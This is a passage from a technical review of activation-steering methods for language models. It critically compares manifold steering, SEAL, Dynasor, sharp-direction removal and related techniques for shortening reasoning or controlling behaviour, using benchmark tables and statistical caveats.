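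The formula fits well. Xu and colleagues tested it on Gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using questions about psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench. For difference-in-means vectors, the average R² (the share of the variation that the formula explains) was 0.98 for both preference and utility in Gemma, and 0.97 for preference and 0.98 for utility in Qwen.

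However, these fits are weak evidence for a manifold. The utility curve has up to eight adjustable constants and only has to match a smooth hump, so many other formulas would probably fit about as well. Xu and colleagues never measured how far any activation was from a manifold. They also assume that the steering direction has almost no direct effect on utility, which leaves loss of reliability as the only cause of a decline. And because utility depends on two fixed answers, it would fall even if steering shifted the model toward a third, fluent answer.

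Their manifold also differs in shape from the principal subspace, which is flat. In their picture, the straight line along which steering moves an activation can cross the manifold at two separate points, one in each direction, whereas a line that meets a flat subspace at two points lies entirely inside it. If they are right, steering within the principal subspace could still take an activation off the manifold.

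This kind of decline can also happen without sampling error. Xu and colleagues found similar curves for steering vectors trained by gradient descent and for direct changes to the model's weights. Their remedy, SPLIT, trains the intervention to widen the gap between the two answers while keeping both probable, and it doesn't use projection. On AxBench, a SPLIT vector in Gemma scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 1.06 for difference-in-means.

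The claim that steering gives later layers unfamiliar activations has firmer support. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* finds that steering with random vectors almost surely produces activations that no prompt would, and it extends this result to difference-in-means vectors, though this alone doesn't make the activations harmful.

In the other study, Braun suggests that steering may push activations off the data manifold, so that later layers have to process representations they were never trained on. Braun offers this as one of several hypotheses for steering's limitations and doesn't test it. The experiments used one model, Llama 2-7B-Chat, and measured how steering changed its choice between two answers on 36 datasets, not the quality of longer text.

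Braun mainly wanted to explain why steering is unreliable. Steering moved about a third of the test samples in the wrong direction. The vectors worked best when the example pairs used to build them differed in similar directions, and Braun attributes most of the unreliability to disagreement between these directions. On that view, even a vector entirely inside the principal subspace can fail because no single direction represents the behaviour well.

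Braun's measurements suggest that sampling error adds a moderate amount of irrelevant material to a steering vector. For most datasets, a vector computed from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector computed from all 500. The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than it is. Even at a cosine of 0.9, a vector of length 1 has a component of 0.44 perpendicular to the vector it is compared with.

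Braun also computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they worked about equally well on average. They often worked on different samples, and the vector from one type of prompt tended to do badly on samples where many of the others did well. The similar average performance would be expected if the vectors shared a small useful part and the rest was unnecessary. Given the differences between samples, the parts that differed may have interfered, or the behaviour may have several directions that each work on different inputs.

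## How manifold steering works and what it achieved

If the discarded component does the harm, removing it before steering should prevent the harm. Huang and colleagues, who presented this method at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, carry it out separately for each model:

1. Take 20,000 random questions from OpenMathInstruct-2, a large open collection of maths problems with solutions. Have the model answer each one five times, at a temperature of 0.6 and with a limit of 16,000 tokens.
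2. Build the redundant set from questions on which all five responses ran to the limit and were full of hesitation words, cutting each response off at "wait". Build the concise set from the prompts of questions on which all five responses took under 1,000 tokens and contained no hesitation words. Retain 500 examples of each.
3. Record the activation at the last token of every example, at a chosen layer.
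4. Draw 100 examples from each set, drop the outliers, and compute the difference-in-means direction r, rescaled to length 1.
5. Run PCA on all 1,000 activations and form the projection P onto the top k components.
6. Project r and rescale it to length 1 again: r̂ = Pr / ‖Pr‖.
7. While the model writes, ablate r̂ at every layer and token position: h' = h − α r̂(r̂ᵀh).

The first step takes nearly all of the computation. The 500 redundant questions alone require about 40 million tokens of text, but only once per model. After that, steering takes one dot product and one subtraction per layer for each token. The two sets also differ in question difficulty and in where the activations come from, so r may reflect more than overthinking.

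### The choice of k

Huang and colleagues mention only k = 10 and report no results for other values. With k = 1, the subspace would be a single line, so projecting and rescaling would turn almost any r into the first principal component or its opposite, and the difference between the two means would determine only the sign.

At the other extreme, keeping all the directions along which the PCA sample varies would leave r unchanged, because r is a difference between averages of activations that are also in that sample and so already lies in the span of those directions. A sample of 1,000 activations has at most 999 such directions.

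So k sets how far manifold steering departs from ordinary steering. If interference causes the rebound, raising k from 10 towards 999 should gradually bring it back. The same experiment would test whether ten components are too few. If they are, a somewhat larger k would shorten the reasoning with a smaller loss of accuracy.

### Layers and strengths

Huang and colleagues chose a layer and a strength for each model:

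| Model | Layers in the model | Layer that supplies r̂ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 28 | 27 | 0.7 |
| R1-7B | 28 | 27 | 0.3 |
| R1-8B | 32 | 31 | 0.5 |
| R1-14B | 48 | 47 | 0.3 |

If the numbering starts at 0, as is usual in code, these are the last layers, so the direction comes from the end of the network. But step 7 applies it at every layer. Activations at earlier layers may vary along other directions, so r̂ may lie partly outside those layers' principal subspaces.

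They made both choices by comparing accuracy and length on MATH500, which is also one of their test benchmarks. This probably makes the MATH500 results look slightly better than they should. The other benchmarks are a cleaner test because the settings were already fixed.

### SEAL and Dynasor

Huang and colleagues compare manifold steering with two other methods that leave the model's weights alone. SEAL is also a steering method. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, split a chain of thought at its double line breaks and use keywords to sort the pieces into three types. Execution thoughts carry the solution forward, reflection thoughts check it, and transition thoughts switch to another approach. The steering vector is

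S = H̄_E − H̄_RT,

where H̄_E is the average activation at the line breaks of execution thoughts and H̄_RT is the average for the other two types together. SEAL adds S to the activation at a single layer, and only when the model has just written a double line break. At that point the model is about to start a new thought, and the vector makes it more likely to carry on with the solution. This is a much lighter intervention than ablating a direction at every layer and token.

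Dynasor shortens reasoning without changing the activations. *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (2024) introduced it as a system for serving many requests at once, which ends a request early when a measure of the model's certainty is high enough. In Huang and colleagues' configuration, Dynasor interrupts the model every 32 tokens to prompt it for a final answer, and stops the reasoning once certainty passes a threshold. Stopping early often leaves out the working, so they also had the model write a complete solution at the end, which takes extra tokens. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasoning Without Self-Doubt* that certainty probing saves up to 29% of tokens on maths benchmarks without loss of accuracy.

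Neither method uses the direction r, so comparing manifold steering with them can show how well it works overall, but not how much of its success comes from projection.

### Results on maths problems

The main experiment covers GSM8K, MATH500 and two harder benchmarks, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, which are sets of 40 and 30 problems from American school competitions. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens per response:

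| Model | Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | unsteered | 76.7% / 2,035 | 76.4% / 4,762 | 70.0% / 7,089 | 26.7% / 11,352 |
| | Dynasor | 77.1% / 1,035 | 77.2% / 3,694 | 72.5% / 6,505 | 26.7% / 10,564 |
| | SEAL | 76.9% / 1,076 | 77.8% / 3,721 | 70.0% / 6,418 | 26.7% / 10,437 |
| | manifold steering | 77.2% / 593 | 78.6% / 3,458 | 72.5% / 6,236 | 30.0% / 10,134 |
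| R1-7B | unsteered | 87.5% / 1,143 | 88.2% / 3,824 | 87.5% / 5,871 | 50.0% / 10,784 |
| | Dynasor | 87.6% / 732 | 88.2% / 2,723 | 85.0% / 5,121 | 46.7% / 9,864 |
| | SEAL | 87.7% / 829 | 87.8% / 2,651 | 85.0% / 4,750 | 46.7% / 9,394 |
| | manifold steering | 87.6% / 440 | 88.4% / 2,239 | 87.5% / 4,440 | 53.3% / 8,457 |
| R1-8B | unsteered | 82.7% / 1,217 | 87.8% / 4,009 | 85.0% / 5,723 | 33.3% / 11,278 |
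| | Dynasor | 82.9% / 826 | 88.0% / 3,171 | 82.5% / 5,019 | 46.7% / 9,901 |
| | SEAL | 82.7% / 749 | 87.4% / 3,091 | 85.0% / 4,731 | 46.7% / 9,789 |
| | manifold steering | 82.8% / 542 | 88.0% / 2,873 | 85.0% / 4,400 | 50.0% / 9,457 |
| R1-14B | unsteered | 93.2% / 742 | 92.8% / 3,496 | 90.0% / 5,484 | 66.7% / 9,986 |
| | Dynasor | 93.4% / 596 | 92.6% / 3,233 | 92.5% / 4,817 | 63.3% / 8,941 |
| | SEAL | 93.6% / 583 | 92.8% / 3,139 | 87.5% / 4,470 | 60.0% / 8,563 |
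| | manifold steering | 93.6% / 438 | 92.8% / 2,074 | 90.0% / 4,061 | 63.3% / 8,132 |

Manifold steering gave the shortest responses in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest reduction was 71%, for R1-1.5B on GSM8K. On MATH500, R1-7B's responses became 41% shorter, calculated from the token counts (Huang and colleagues report 42%). Guan and colleagues, judging in hindsight, found about twice that share of R1-7B's reasoning on the same benchmark redundant. On AIME 2024 the reductions were smaller, between 11% and 22%.

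Huang and colleagues conclude that overthinking is more pronounced on simple problems. The percentage reductions in tokens fit this, but in absolute terms the three larger models saved the most tokens on AIME. R1-7B saved 703 tokens per problem on GSM8K and 2,327 on AIME. The token cap also lowers the measured saving on hard problems, because it cuts off the longest unsteered responses.

Accuracy was at least as high as without steering in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception was R1-14B, which solved 19 AIME problems instead of 20. AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Every AIME score in the table corresponds to a whole number of problems, which suggests that each model answered each problem only once. With one random response per problem, a score near 50% can vary between runs with a standard deviation of up to 9 points. The one-problem gains for R1-1.5B and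 R1-7B are therefore almost no evidence that steering improved accuracy.

R1-8B's gain on AIME, from 10 problems to 15, is harder to dismiss. But Dynasor and SEAL each gained four problems on the same model, so the unsteered run may have scored low by chance. The token cap could also explain the gain. Unsteered responses averaged 11,278 tokens, so many of them may have hit the cap before reaching an answer, and any method that shortens the reasoning would let some of them finish. If so, a higher cap would shrink the gain.

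The results on the larger benchmarks are more reliable. The standard deviation from random sampling is at most about 2 points on MATH500 and about 1 point on GSM8K. These results are good evidence that steering at the chosen settings causes little or no loss of accuracy on these problems. They don't establish that steering improves accuracy, since most of the differences are a few tenths of a point.

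### How strong the SEAL comparison is

SEAL's developers tested two of the same models on two of the same benchmarks, which gives a check on the SEAL results above:

| Model and benchmark | Unsteered, Chen and colleagues | SEAL, Chen and colleagues | SEAL, Huang and colleagues | Manifold steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B, GSM8K | 74.1% / 2,015 | 82.0% / 999 | 76.9% / 1,076 | 77.2% / 593 |
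| R1-1.5B, MATH500 | 67.0% / 4,526 | 78.0% / 3,154 | 77.8% / 3,721 | 78.6% / 3,458 |
| R1-7B, GSM8K | 88.0% / 1,142 | 88.4% / 811 | 87.7% / 829 | 87.6% / 440 |
| R1-7B, MATH500 | 85.8% / 3,389 | 89.4% / 2,661 | 87.8% / 2,651 | 88.4% / 2,239 |

The two sets of SEAL results agree well on length for R1-7B but less well for R1-1.5B. With R1-1.5B on MATH500, the original SEAL responses were shorter than those from manifold steering, with almost the same accuracy. On GSM8K, the manifold steering responses were far shorter, but SEAL's original accuracy was nearly 5 points higher.

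A difference in decoding may explain part of this. Chen and colleagues used greedy decoding in their main experiments, so the model always wrote the most probable token. Duan and colleagues found that less randomness leads to more loops, so R1-1.5B probably looped more often in the SEAL experiments. That would explain its low unsteered accuracy of 67.0% on MATH500. It would also explain the size of SEAL's improvement, since a method that prevents loops can correct more answers when loops are common. Chen and colleagues credit SEAL with keeping the model from rechecking endlessly. Huang and colleagues state that all models used random sampling, but their description of SEAL mentions greedy decoding, so it is unclear which produced their SEAL results.

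Huang and colleagues also tuned the two methods unequally. They selected a layer and a strength for manifold steering in each model, but they describe only one setting for SEAL, layer 20 with α = 1. Chen and colleagues chose that setting for R1-1.5B and R1-7B. They used layer 55 for the larger QwQ-32B-Preview, and their main experiments don't include R1-8B or R1-14B. Layer 20 may well be too early in R1-14B, which has 48 layers. SEAL shortened that model's MATH500 responses by only 10%, compared with 41% for manifold steering, and a better layer might have narrowed the gap.

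### Other tasks and running time

Huang and colleagues also tested r̂, the direction derived from maths problems, on programming tasks from LiveCodeBench and science questions from GPQA Diamond. Steering shortened responses by 12–27% while maintaining accuracy. This suggests that r̂ captures something more general about long reasoning, since a direction that only suppressed some habit of mathematical writing would be unlikely to have this effect.

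This kind of transfer can also happen without projection. Chen and colleagues found that SEAL's vector, which also comes from maths problems, shortened R1-7B's responses on LiveCodeBench by 13% and raised accuracy from 44.5% to 51.7%. Huang and colleagues report that projection also helped with a quite different behaviour, refusal in an ordinary chat model.

On MATH500, R1-7B took an average of 1.74 seconds per problem without steering, 1.05 with manifold steering, 1.37 with SEAL and 39.89 with Dynasor. Manifold steering cut running time by 40% and tokens by 41%, so the ablation itself adds very little time.

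The Dynasor figure needs more care. Without steering, 3,824 tokens in 1.74 seconds is about 2,200 tokens per second. That is much too fast for a model of this size writing one response at a time on a single GPU, so the model must have been answering many problems in parallel, with the total time divided among them. With Dynasor, the rate was only 68 tokens per second, which is plausible for one problem at a time. Huang and colleagues attribute the delay partly to Dynasor being unsuitable for parallel processing.

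Hao AI Lab designed Dynasor for that purpose, however, and the system described in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* groups related requests so that they can share computation. The lab advertises a demonstration in which Dynasor makes R1-7B about 5.7 times faster on MATH500. That demonstration probably uses a favourable problem, since the lab's average saving is 29% of tokens. But the slowdown to 39.89 seconds probably reflects how Dynasor was run in this experiment more than the overhead of early stopping in general.

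### Stronger steering

With r̂, R1-7B's responses on MATH500 were already shorter at α = 0.1 and kept getting shorter as α rose. At α = 0.5 they were 77.1% shorter, averaging about 880 tokens. Length did not rebound as it had with unprojected steering, but accuracy fell. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to reasoning that is too quick for complex problems, and they chose α = 0.3 as a compromise. Their explanation is plausible, because with an average of 880 tokens, at most 5% of responses can have reached the token cap.

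*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) argues that this risk comes with any fixed push away from overthinking. Such a push has no target, so it can move the model past concise reasoning to reasoning that is too short. Projection changes the direction of the push but doesn't give it a stopping point. Huang and colleagues suggest that adapting α to the difficulty of the problem might help.

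They also take the strong effect at α = 0.1 as a sign that r̂ is a purer direction than r, but there are two other reasons to expect it at such a low setting.

One is that ablation accumulates from layer to layer, even when the layers keep writing along r̂. Suppose that each of R1-7B's 28 layers writes the same amount w along r̂, and that ablation follows each layer. Without steering, the component along r̂ at the end is 28w. With strength α it is

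w(1 − α)(1 − (1 − α)²⁸)/α,

which is 8.5w at α = 0.1, 2.3w at α = 0.3 and 1.0w at α = 0.5. In this simplified case, even the lowest strength removes 70% of the component by the last layer.

The other reason is the rescaling in step 6. Take an activation inside the principal subspace whose component along r̂ is c. Ablating r̂ removes αc of that component, while ablating the original r removes only α‖Pr‖²c, because part of r lies outside the subspace. If a fifth of r's squared norm survived projection, for instance, α = 0.3 with projection would remove as much along r̂ at a single layer as α = 1.5 without it. The same α therefore steers more strongly after projection. Comparing the two methods at equal reductions in length or reporting ‖Pr‖ would avoid this problem.

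### Directions from other layers

In a revised version of the paper, Huang and colleagues added tests of directions from other layers. The first version by Huang and colleagues had the same main results but no such tests. Each cell again gives accuracy and average tokens, all on MATH500:

| Layer that supplies r̂ | R1-1.5B | R1-7B | R1-8B | R1-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsteered | 76.4% / 4,762 | 88.2% / 3,824 | 87.8% / 4,009 | 92.8% / 3,496 |
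| 1 | 76.6% / 4,472 | 88.4% / 3,685 | 87.2% / 3,896 | 92.4% / 3,384 |
| 5 | 77.0% / 4,434 | 88.0% / 3,665 | 87.8% / 3,820 | 92.4% / 3,420 |
| 10 | 76.4% / 4,223 | 88.2% / 3,701 | 88.2% / 3,654 | 92.0% / 3,095 |
| 15 | 57.6% / 1,469 | 84.4% / 2,713 | 75.6% / 2,950 | 92.2% / 2,958 |
| 20 | 74.8% / 3,930 | 80.6% / 1,906 | 86.4% / 3,280 | 92.6% / 2,857 |
| 25 | 67.4% / 1,179 | 72.2% / 1,070 | 71.8% / 1,856 | 89.8% / 2,398 |
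| 30 | – | – | 87.6% / 2,975 | 80.4% / 1,814 |
| 35 | – | – | – | 87.4% / 2,207 |
| 40 | – | – | – | 84.6% / 1,836 |
| 45 | – | – | – | 82.4% / 1,625 |
| chosen layer | 78.6% / 3,458 | 88.4% / 2,239 | 88.0% / 2,873 | 92.8% / 2,074 |

Later layers work better less consistently than Huang and colleagues conclude. Directions from the first ten layers have little effect. Many from later layers shorten the reasoning a great deal but also reduce accuracy. Every model lost at least 12 points at its worst layer, and R1-1.5B lost almost 19 at layer 15. Accuracy returns to its unsteered level, with the reasoning still much shorter, only at or near the end of the network. This recovery is sometimes very abrupt. R1-14B's accuracy was 82.4% with the direction from layer 45 and 92.8% with the one from layer 47.

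All of these directions went through the same projection, and each lies inside the principal subspace of the layer it came from. Projection therefore doesn't protect accuracy by itself. The discarded component may still do harm, but a direction within the principal subspace can do a lot of harm too.

Too little thinking explains some of the accuracy losses but probably not all of them, and some of these directions may damage the reasoning itself. With the direction from layer 15, R1-8B's responses averaged 2,950 tokens, slightly more than with the direction from layer 31, yet accuracy was 12 points lower. R1-14B's responses were also longer with the direction from layer 35 than with the one from layer 47, but accuracy was 5 points lower.

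Steering strength could also explain part of the difference between layers. The results at the chosen layers match those in the main experiment, so Huang and colleagues presumably used one fixed α per model at every layer. For R1-7B, the direction from layer 25 at that strength shortened responses nearly as much as the direction from layer 27 did at α = 0.5, where accuracy had also fallen. Layer 25 might have been usable at a lower α. Finding the layer with the best direction would require varying α at each layer and comparing accuracy at equal response lengths.

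## The case that the principal subspace is the wrong one to keep

Huang and colleagues' own layer tests show that a direction can lie inside the principal subspace and still lower a model's accuracy by many points. Perhaps variance is a poor way to choose which directions to keep. It measures how much activations differ between inputs along a direction, not how strongly the later layers respond to a push along it or whether the differences have anything to do with the behaviour of interest. The topic of a question, for example, could account for a lot of variance and be irrelevant to overthinking.

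Other researchers have cleaned steering vectors by different criteria. Some remove a few suspect directions and keep the remaining thousands, which is almost the opposite of manifold steering, which keeps only a few. Others also keep only a few directions, but choose them by comparing several behaviours.

### Removing the most sensitive directions

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, choose directions by how sensitive the model's output is to them. They start from a loss that measures how well a steering vector works. Each task has a target token that would begin a suitable answer, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. For a vector v added at one layer, the loss is

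L(v) = −E[log p(y | x, v)],

where x is a prompt, y is the target token, and E is the average over prompts. The loss is low when steering makes the target token likely.

The steering Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to v. For a unit vector u, uᵀHu is the curvature of the loss along u. Where curvature is high, a small change to v along u can change the loss a lot. Azizi and colleagues call the eigenvectors of H with the largest absolute eigenvalues the sharp directions.

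A small component along a sharp direction can matter more than everything else in the vector. Suppose that moving v by a along one axis and b along another raises the loss by 50a² + 0.5b². The vector (0.2, 0.98) has only 4% of its squared length on the first axis, but that axis adds 2 to the loss while the second adds about 0.48. The first axis therefore accounts for about 81% of the increase.

Computing the whole matrix would be slow, because v has 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions in the models they tested. Azizi and colleagues instead compute products of H with single vectors, from the gradients of the loss at two nearby points:

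Hu ≈ [∇L(v + δu) − ∇L(v − δu)] / (2δ), with δ = 0.01.

The Lanczos algorithm turns 40 such products into estimates of the most extreme eigenvectors. This takes 12 prompts and about 40 seconds per layer on one GPU. They then subtract the vector's components along the 15 sharpest directions e₁, …, e₁₅:

v_clean = v − Σ eᵢ(eᵢᵀv).

They call this step sharp removal. The 15 directions together accounted for 1–5% of the squared length of their difference-in-means vectors, so removing these directions shortens each vector by at most 3% and rotates it by at most 13 degrees.

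This small change had a large effect on the text. The tests used three instruction-tuned chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Each vector came from 20 pairs of examples and was meant to make the models more positive, more willing to correct misconceptions, or more likely to refuse harmful requests. The cleaned vector scored better than the original in all 25 combinations of model, layer and task. On one Mistral layer, the sentiment score, which runs from −1 to 1, rose from 0.67 to 0.97. On one Qwen layer, removing a single direction raised the refusal rate from 44% to 90%.

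Each of these scores came from only 50 responses, so any one of the smaller gains is uncertain. Azizi and colleagues repeated the ten combinations on correcting misconceptions with 200 responses each, and the cleaned vector again scored higher in all ten, by 0.011 to 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing more directions doesn't always help. On one Llama layer, performance on this task was best with five directions removed and worse with 25.

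### How much the better scores prove

Azizi and colleagues also measured how far steering moved the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. On Llama, the original vector produced a divergence of about 19 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Removing the sharp part, which was 2.6% of the vector's squared length, reduced the divergence by a factor of 3–4.

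Some reduction is built into the method. For a small change Δ in the activation, the KL divergence is approximately

½ ΔᵀFΔ, with F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J,

where p contains the next-token probabilities and J describes how the model's output scores respond to the activation. The part of H that Azizi and colleagues expect to dominate is the average of this same F, multiplied by α². The sharp directions are therefore roughly the ones that change the next-token probabilities most, and taking them out should bring the model closer to its unsteered behaviour. The size of the reduction is still informative, since they estimated H from the first generated token at α = 1 and measured the divergence over whole responses at α = 3.

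They also steered with the sharp part alone, again got about 19 nats, and conclude that this part accounts for essentially all of the original divergence. But they rescaled the sharp part first. If they scaled it to the length of the full vector, they made it about six times longer than it was in that vector. The removal test is better evidence because it leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

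The claim that sharp directions reverse the intended behaviour is weaker than it looks. With the sharp part alone, an unwanted first token was more likely than the target token on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer. With random directions, the figure was 60–86% in most cases. Much of the apparent reversal may therefore occur because the target tokens were unlikely to begin with.

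Another possible explanation for the better scores is that removal weakens the steering. Azizi and colleagues compared the vectors at one fixed strength per task, α = 3 or α = 5. If the original vector was too strong at that setting, anything that weakened it would have helped. Their refusal results fit this explanation. At α = 5, a vector meant to increase refusals lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests from 78% to 44%. At α = 2, the vector from the same layer did increase refusals, raising the rate of full refusals on a set of harmless prompts from 4% without steering to 53%. The cleaned vector produced full refusals on only 6% of the harmless prompts at α = 2, which suggests that it steers more weakly at the same α. Comparing the two vectors at equal divergence would show whether removal does more than weaken the steering.

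Azizi and colleagues report a reduction in curvature by a median factor of 4 and a maximum of 12. But each factor is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of H to the sixteenth largest, so it compares the highest possible curvature before and after removal. It doesn't measure the change in curvature along the actual vectors, which was far below the maximum before removal because most of their length lay outside the sharp directions.

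### Sharp directions and principal components

The experiment most relevant to manifold steering is a control in the paper's appendix. Azizi and colleagues ran PCA on Qwen's layer 21 activations on 2,000 Wikipedia passages, and compared the top 15 principal components with the 15 sharp directions from the sentiment task. They used principal angles, which pair up the closest directions of two subspaces. The cosine of each angle is 1 if the paired directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average cosine over the 15 pairs was 0.077, about the same as for two random subspaces.

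The average squared cosine gives the share of the sharp subspace that lies inside the principal subspace. If the cosines average 0.077, that share is between 0.6% and 7.7%, and it would be near 1% if the angles were distributed like those between random subspaces. Projecting onto the principal components would therefore remove at least 92% of the sharp subspace, averaged over its directions, and probably about 99%.

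Projecting onto 15 random directions would remove the sharp directions about as well, because it would remove nearly everything, so the effect has little to do with variance. Manifold steering may therefore help because it happens to discard a few sharp directions, along with much that is harmless or even useful. Huang and colleagues did not propose this explanation. For example, a hypothetical vector might have 20% of its squared length in the principal subspace and 4% in sharp directions outside it. Manifold steering would discard 80% of the squared length to remove that 4%, while sharp removal would discard only the 4%.

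In both accounts, the harm comes mostly from directions outside the principal subspace, but the accounts differ on how many of those directions are harmful. According to Huang and colleagues, later layers work poorly on activations unlike those that occurred in training. If most of the outside directions are flat, meaning that changes along them barely affect the output, this problem arises in only a few of them. However, curvature describes small changes around a moderate steering strength, so a direction that is flat there might not stay flat under much stronger steering.

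One result from the same control favours principal components. When Azizi and colleagues removed the top 15 components from the steering vector, the target token's advantage over the unwanted one was −0.021, compared with +0.006 after sharp removal. This suggests that the principal subspace contained something useful for the task. They didn't test keeping only those components, as manifold steering does.

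The control covers one model, one layer and one task. Its principal components come from general text, whereas Huang and colleagues took theirs from reasoning activations that may have included the contrast between redundant and concise examples, so the overlap could differ in their case. One could repeat the comparison for overthinking by using the marker that closes the think block as the target token, since steering for shorter reasoning makes that marker more likely.

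### Removing question content from reasoning vectors

Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, started from SEAL's contrast between ordinary solution steps and the places where a reasoning model checks its work or changes its approach. They argue that the resulting vector still contains information about the question, because a model tends to check its work or change its approach at harder points, so the two groups of activations come from different contexts.

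To estimate this content, they gave R1-1.5B 100 maths questions one at a time, without any reasoning, and averaged the activations at layer 20 over the tokens of each question. PCA on these 100 averages gives the directions along which the questions differ most. With the top four as the columns of a matrix V, they removed the content from each problem's difference vector d:

d⊥ = d − VVᵀd.

Manifold steering does the reverse and keeps its own principal components. The two sets of components come from different activations, but they may overlap. The concise half of Huang and colleagues' sample consists of prompt activations, taken before any reasoning, so some of the ten directions they keep may well describe differences between questions.

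A test of V also suggests that the directions with the most variance don't carry the most content. Zhuang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which of seven mathematical subjects a question belonged to. It was right 65% of the time with the full activation and 60% of the time after they removed the top two components. Removing the top four lowered this to 25%, compared with about 14% for guessing. Much of the classifier's accuracy therefore depended on the third and fourth components, although the percentages are rough because there were only 100 questions.

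### Choosing stable examples

Zhuang and colleagues' other change, stability filtering, selects which examples go into the vector. They took 541 places where SEAL's keywords had detected a check or a change of approach, and had the model continue ten times from the text just before each one. The stability score is the share of continuations in which the behaviour appeared again. It never reappeared at 54% of the places, and 93.3% scored below 0.8. They kept only the 36 places that scored 0.8 or higher.

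A low score doesn't mean that the keyword was wrong. If a model checks its work at some point with a probability of 20%, the check is real whenever it happens. Zhuang and colleagues' argument is that such places carry a weaker signal. In their model, the activation at a place b is

h_b = z_b δ + μ_b + ε_b,

where δ is the direction of the behaviour, μ_b comes from the context and ε_b is noise. The indicator z_b is 1 if the model is committed to the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Averaging over many places gives δ times the average probability of commitment. They estimate this probability at 0.167 for all 541 places and about 0.9 for the stable ones, so filtering should make the signal 5.4 times stronger. But averaging over 36 places instead of 541 also makes independent noise about 3.9 times larger. On these numbers, the ratio of signal to noise improves only by a factor of about 1.4.

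They tested the two changes separately on MATH500 with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and together with a limit of 4,096:

| Vector | Accuracy at 1,024 tokens | Accuracy at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | 18.2% | 60.8% |
| SEAL | 42.6% | 73.4% |
| SEAL with projection | 44.2% | – |
| SEAL with filtering | 49.6% | – |
| SEAL with both | 50.4% | 78.4% |

Filtering accounts for most of the improvement. With projection alone, the model answered 8 more of the 500 questions correctly than with SEAL, and adding projection to filtering gained 4 over filtering alone. Both differences could be chance, and at two weaker steering strengths the projected vector did slightly worse than SEAL. These results are poor evidence that removing question content helps, but they do suggest that the removed components contained little of the useful direction, since removing them did not clearly lower accuracy.

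Filtering has a clearer effect, probably because the stable places point in a better direction, not because filtering reduces noise. As a control, Zhuang and colleagues built five vectors from 36 places chosen at random. These averaged 42.5%, almost the same as SEAL's 42.6% with all 541. If noise at individual places were limiting SEAL, the smaller samples should have done worse. Huang and colleagues required all five responses to a question to agree, so this kind of selection may have contributed to their results too.

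The tight token limits probably exaggerate all of these gains. Huang and colleagues measured an unsteered accuracy of 76.4% for the same model with a limit of 16,384 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, most responses hit the limit before they finish, so any method that shortens them will raise accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues also chose the stability threshold of 0.8 based on its results on MATH500 itself. However, the combined vector beat SEAL by 5 and 6 points on two related reasoning models without being re-extracted for them.

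Zhuang and colleagues found the highest accuracy at the strongest setting they tried in the useful direction, so they didn't test the range where steering is too strong and a rebound might appear.

### Removing top components from emotion vectors

Researchers have also removed principal components when steering ordinary chat models. In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026) wanted to control how strongly a model expresses emotions such as joy or fear. For each scenario, they took the difference between the activations of an emotional response and a neutral one. They then subtracted each emotion's average difference, ran PCA on what was left, and removed the top components, reasoning that these reflect the topic and style of the scenarios. They used the first principal component of the remainder as the steering vector.

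Emotional intensity rose with steering strength, from 69.5 to 84.2 out of 100 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but this is little evidence that the removal step helped. Yong and colleagues state that ablation studies confirm the value of purifying the vectors, but the main text of their paper doesn't compare results with and without this step. The procedure they describe is also puzzling, because subtracting an emotion's average difference removes the difference-in-means vector itself and leaves only the variation between scenarios. Their plot still shows a separate cluster for each emotion, which one wouldn't expect after that subtraction, so the actual computation may have been different.

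### Keeping directions that distinguish one behaviour from others

Like manifold steering, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* keeps only a few directions. It starts with activations from several classes, one for each behaviour. Let μ_G be the average of the class means, and let δ_c be the difference between the mean of class c and μ_G. The scatter of a class combines its internal covariance Σ_c with its distance from the centre:

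S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ.

For a target class t, the method subtracts the average scatter S̄ of all the other classes, multiplied by a weight w:

A = S_t − wS̄.

The k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues become the columns of a matrix W, and the steering vector is v = WWᵀδ_t.

Suppose the target class has a scatter of 10 along a topic axis and 4 along a behaviour axis, while the other classes average 12 and 0.5. If we chose one direction by the target's scatter alone, we would keep the topic axis. With w = 1, the topic axis scores 10 − 12 = −2 and the behaviour axis scores 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the method keeps the behaviour axis.

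When w = 0, the other classes affect only the centre μ_G, and the method selects directions by the scatter of the target class, much as ordinary PCA would. Tuning selected w = 0 in 5 of 21 combinations of model and emotion, and in those cases a contrast with other emotions brought no further benefit.

One test of the contrastive projection deliberately skewed the training data towards one group of topics. It used ten concepts from AxBench and two training sets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and the other with about 90% of its examples from a single group. Without projection, the second set produced a vector that pointed largely towards the topic, with a cosine of 0.849, and the AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. With the contrastive projection, the cosine was only 0.071 and the score was 0.543. Removing the known topic direction by hand gave a score of 0.583, so the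 contrastive projection recovered most of the loss without topic labels.

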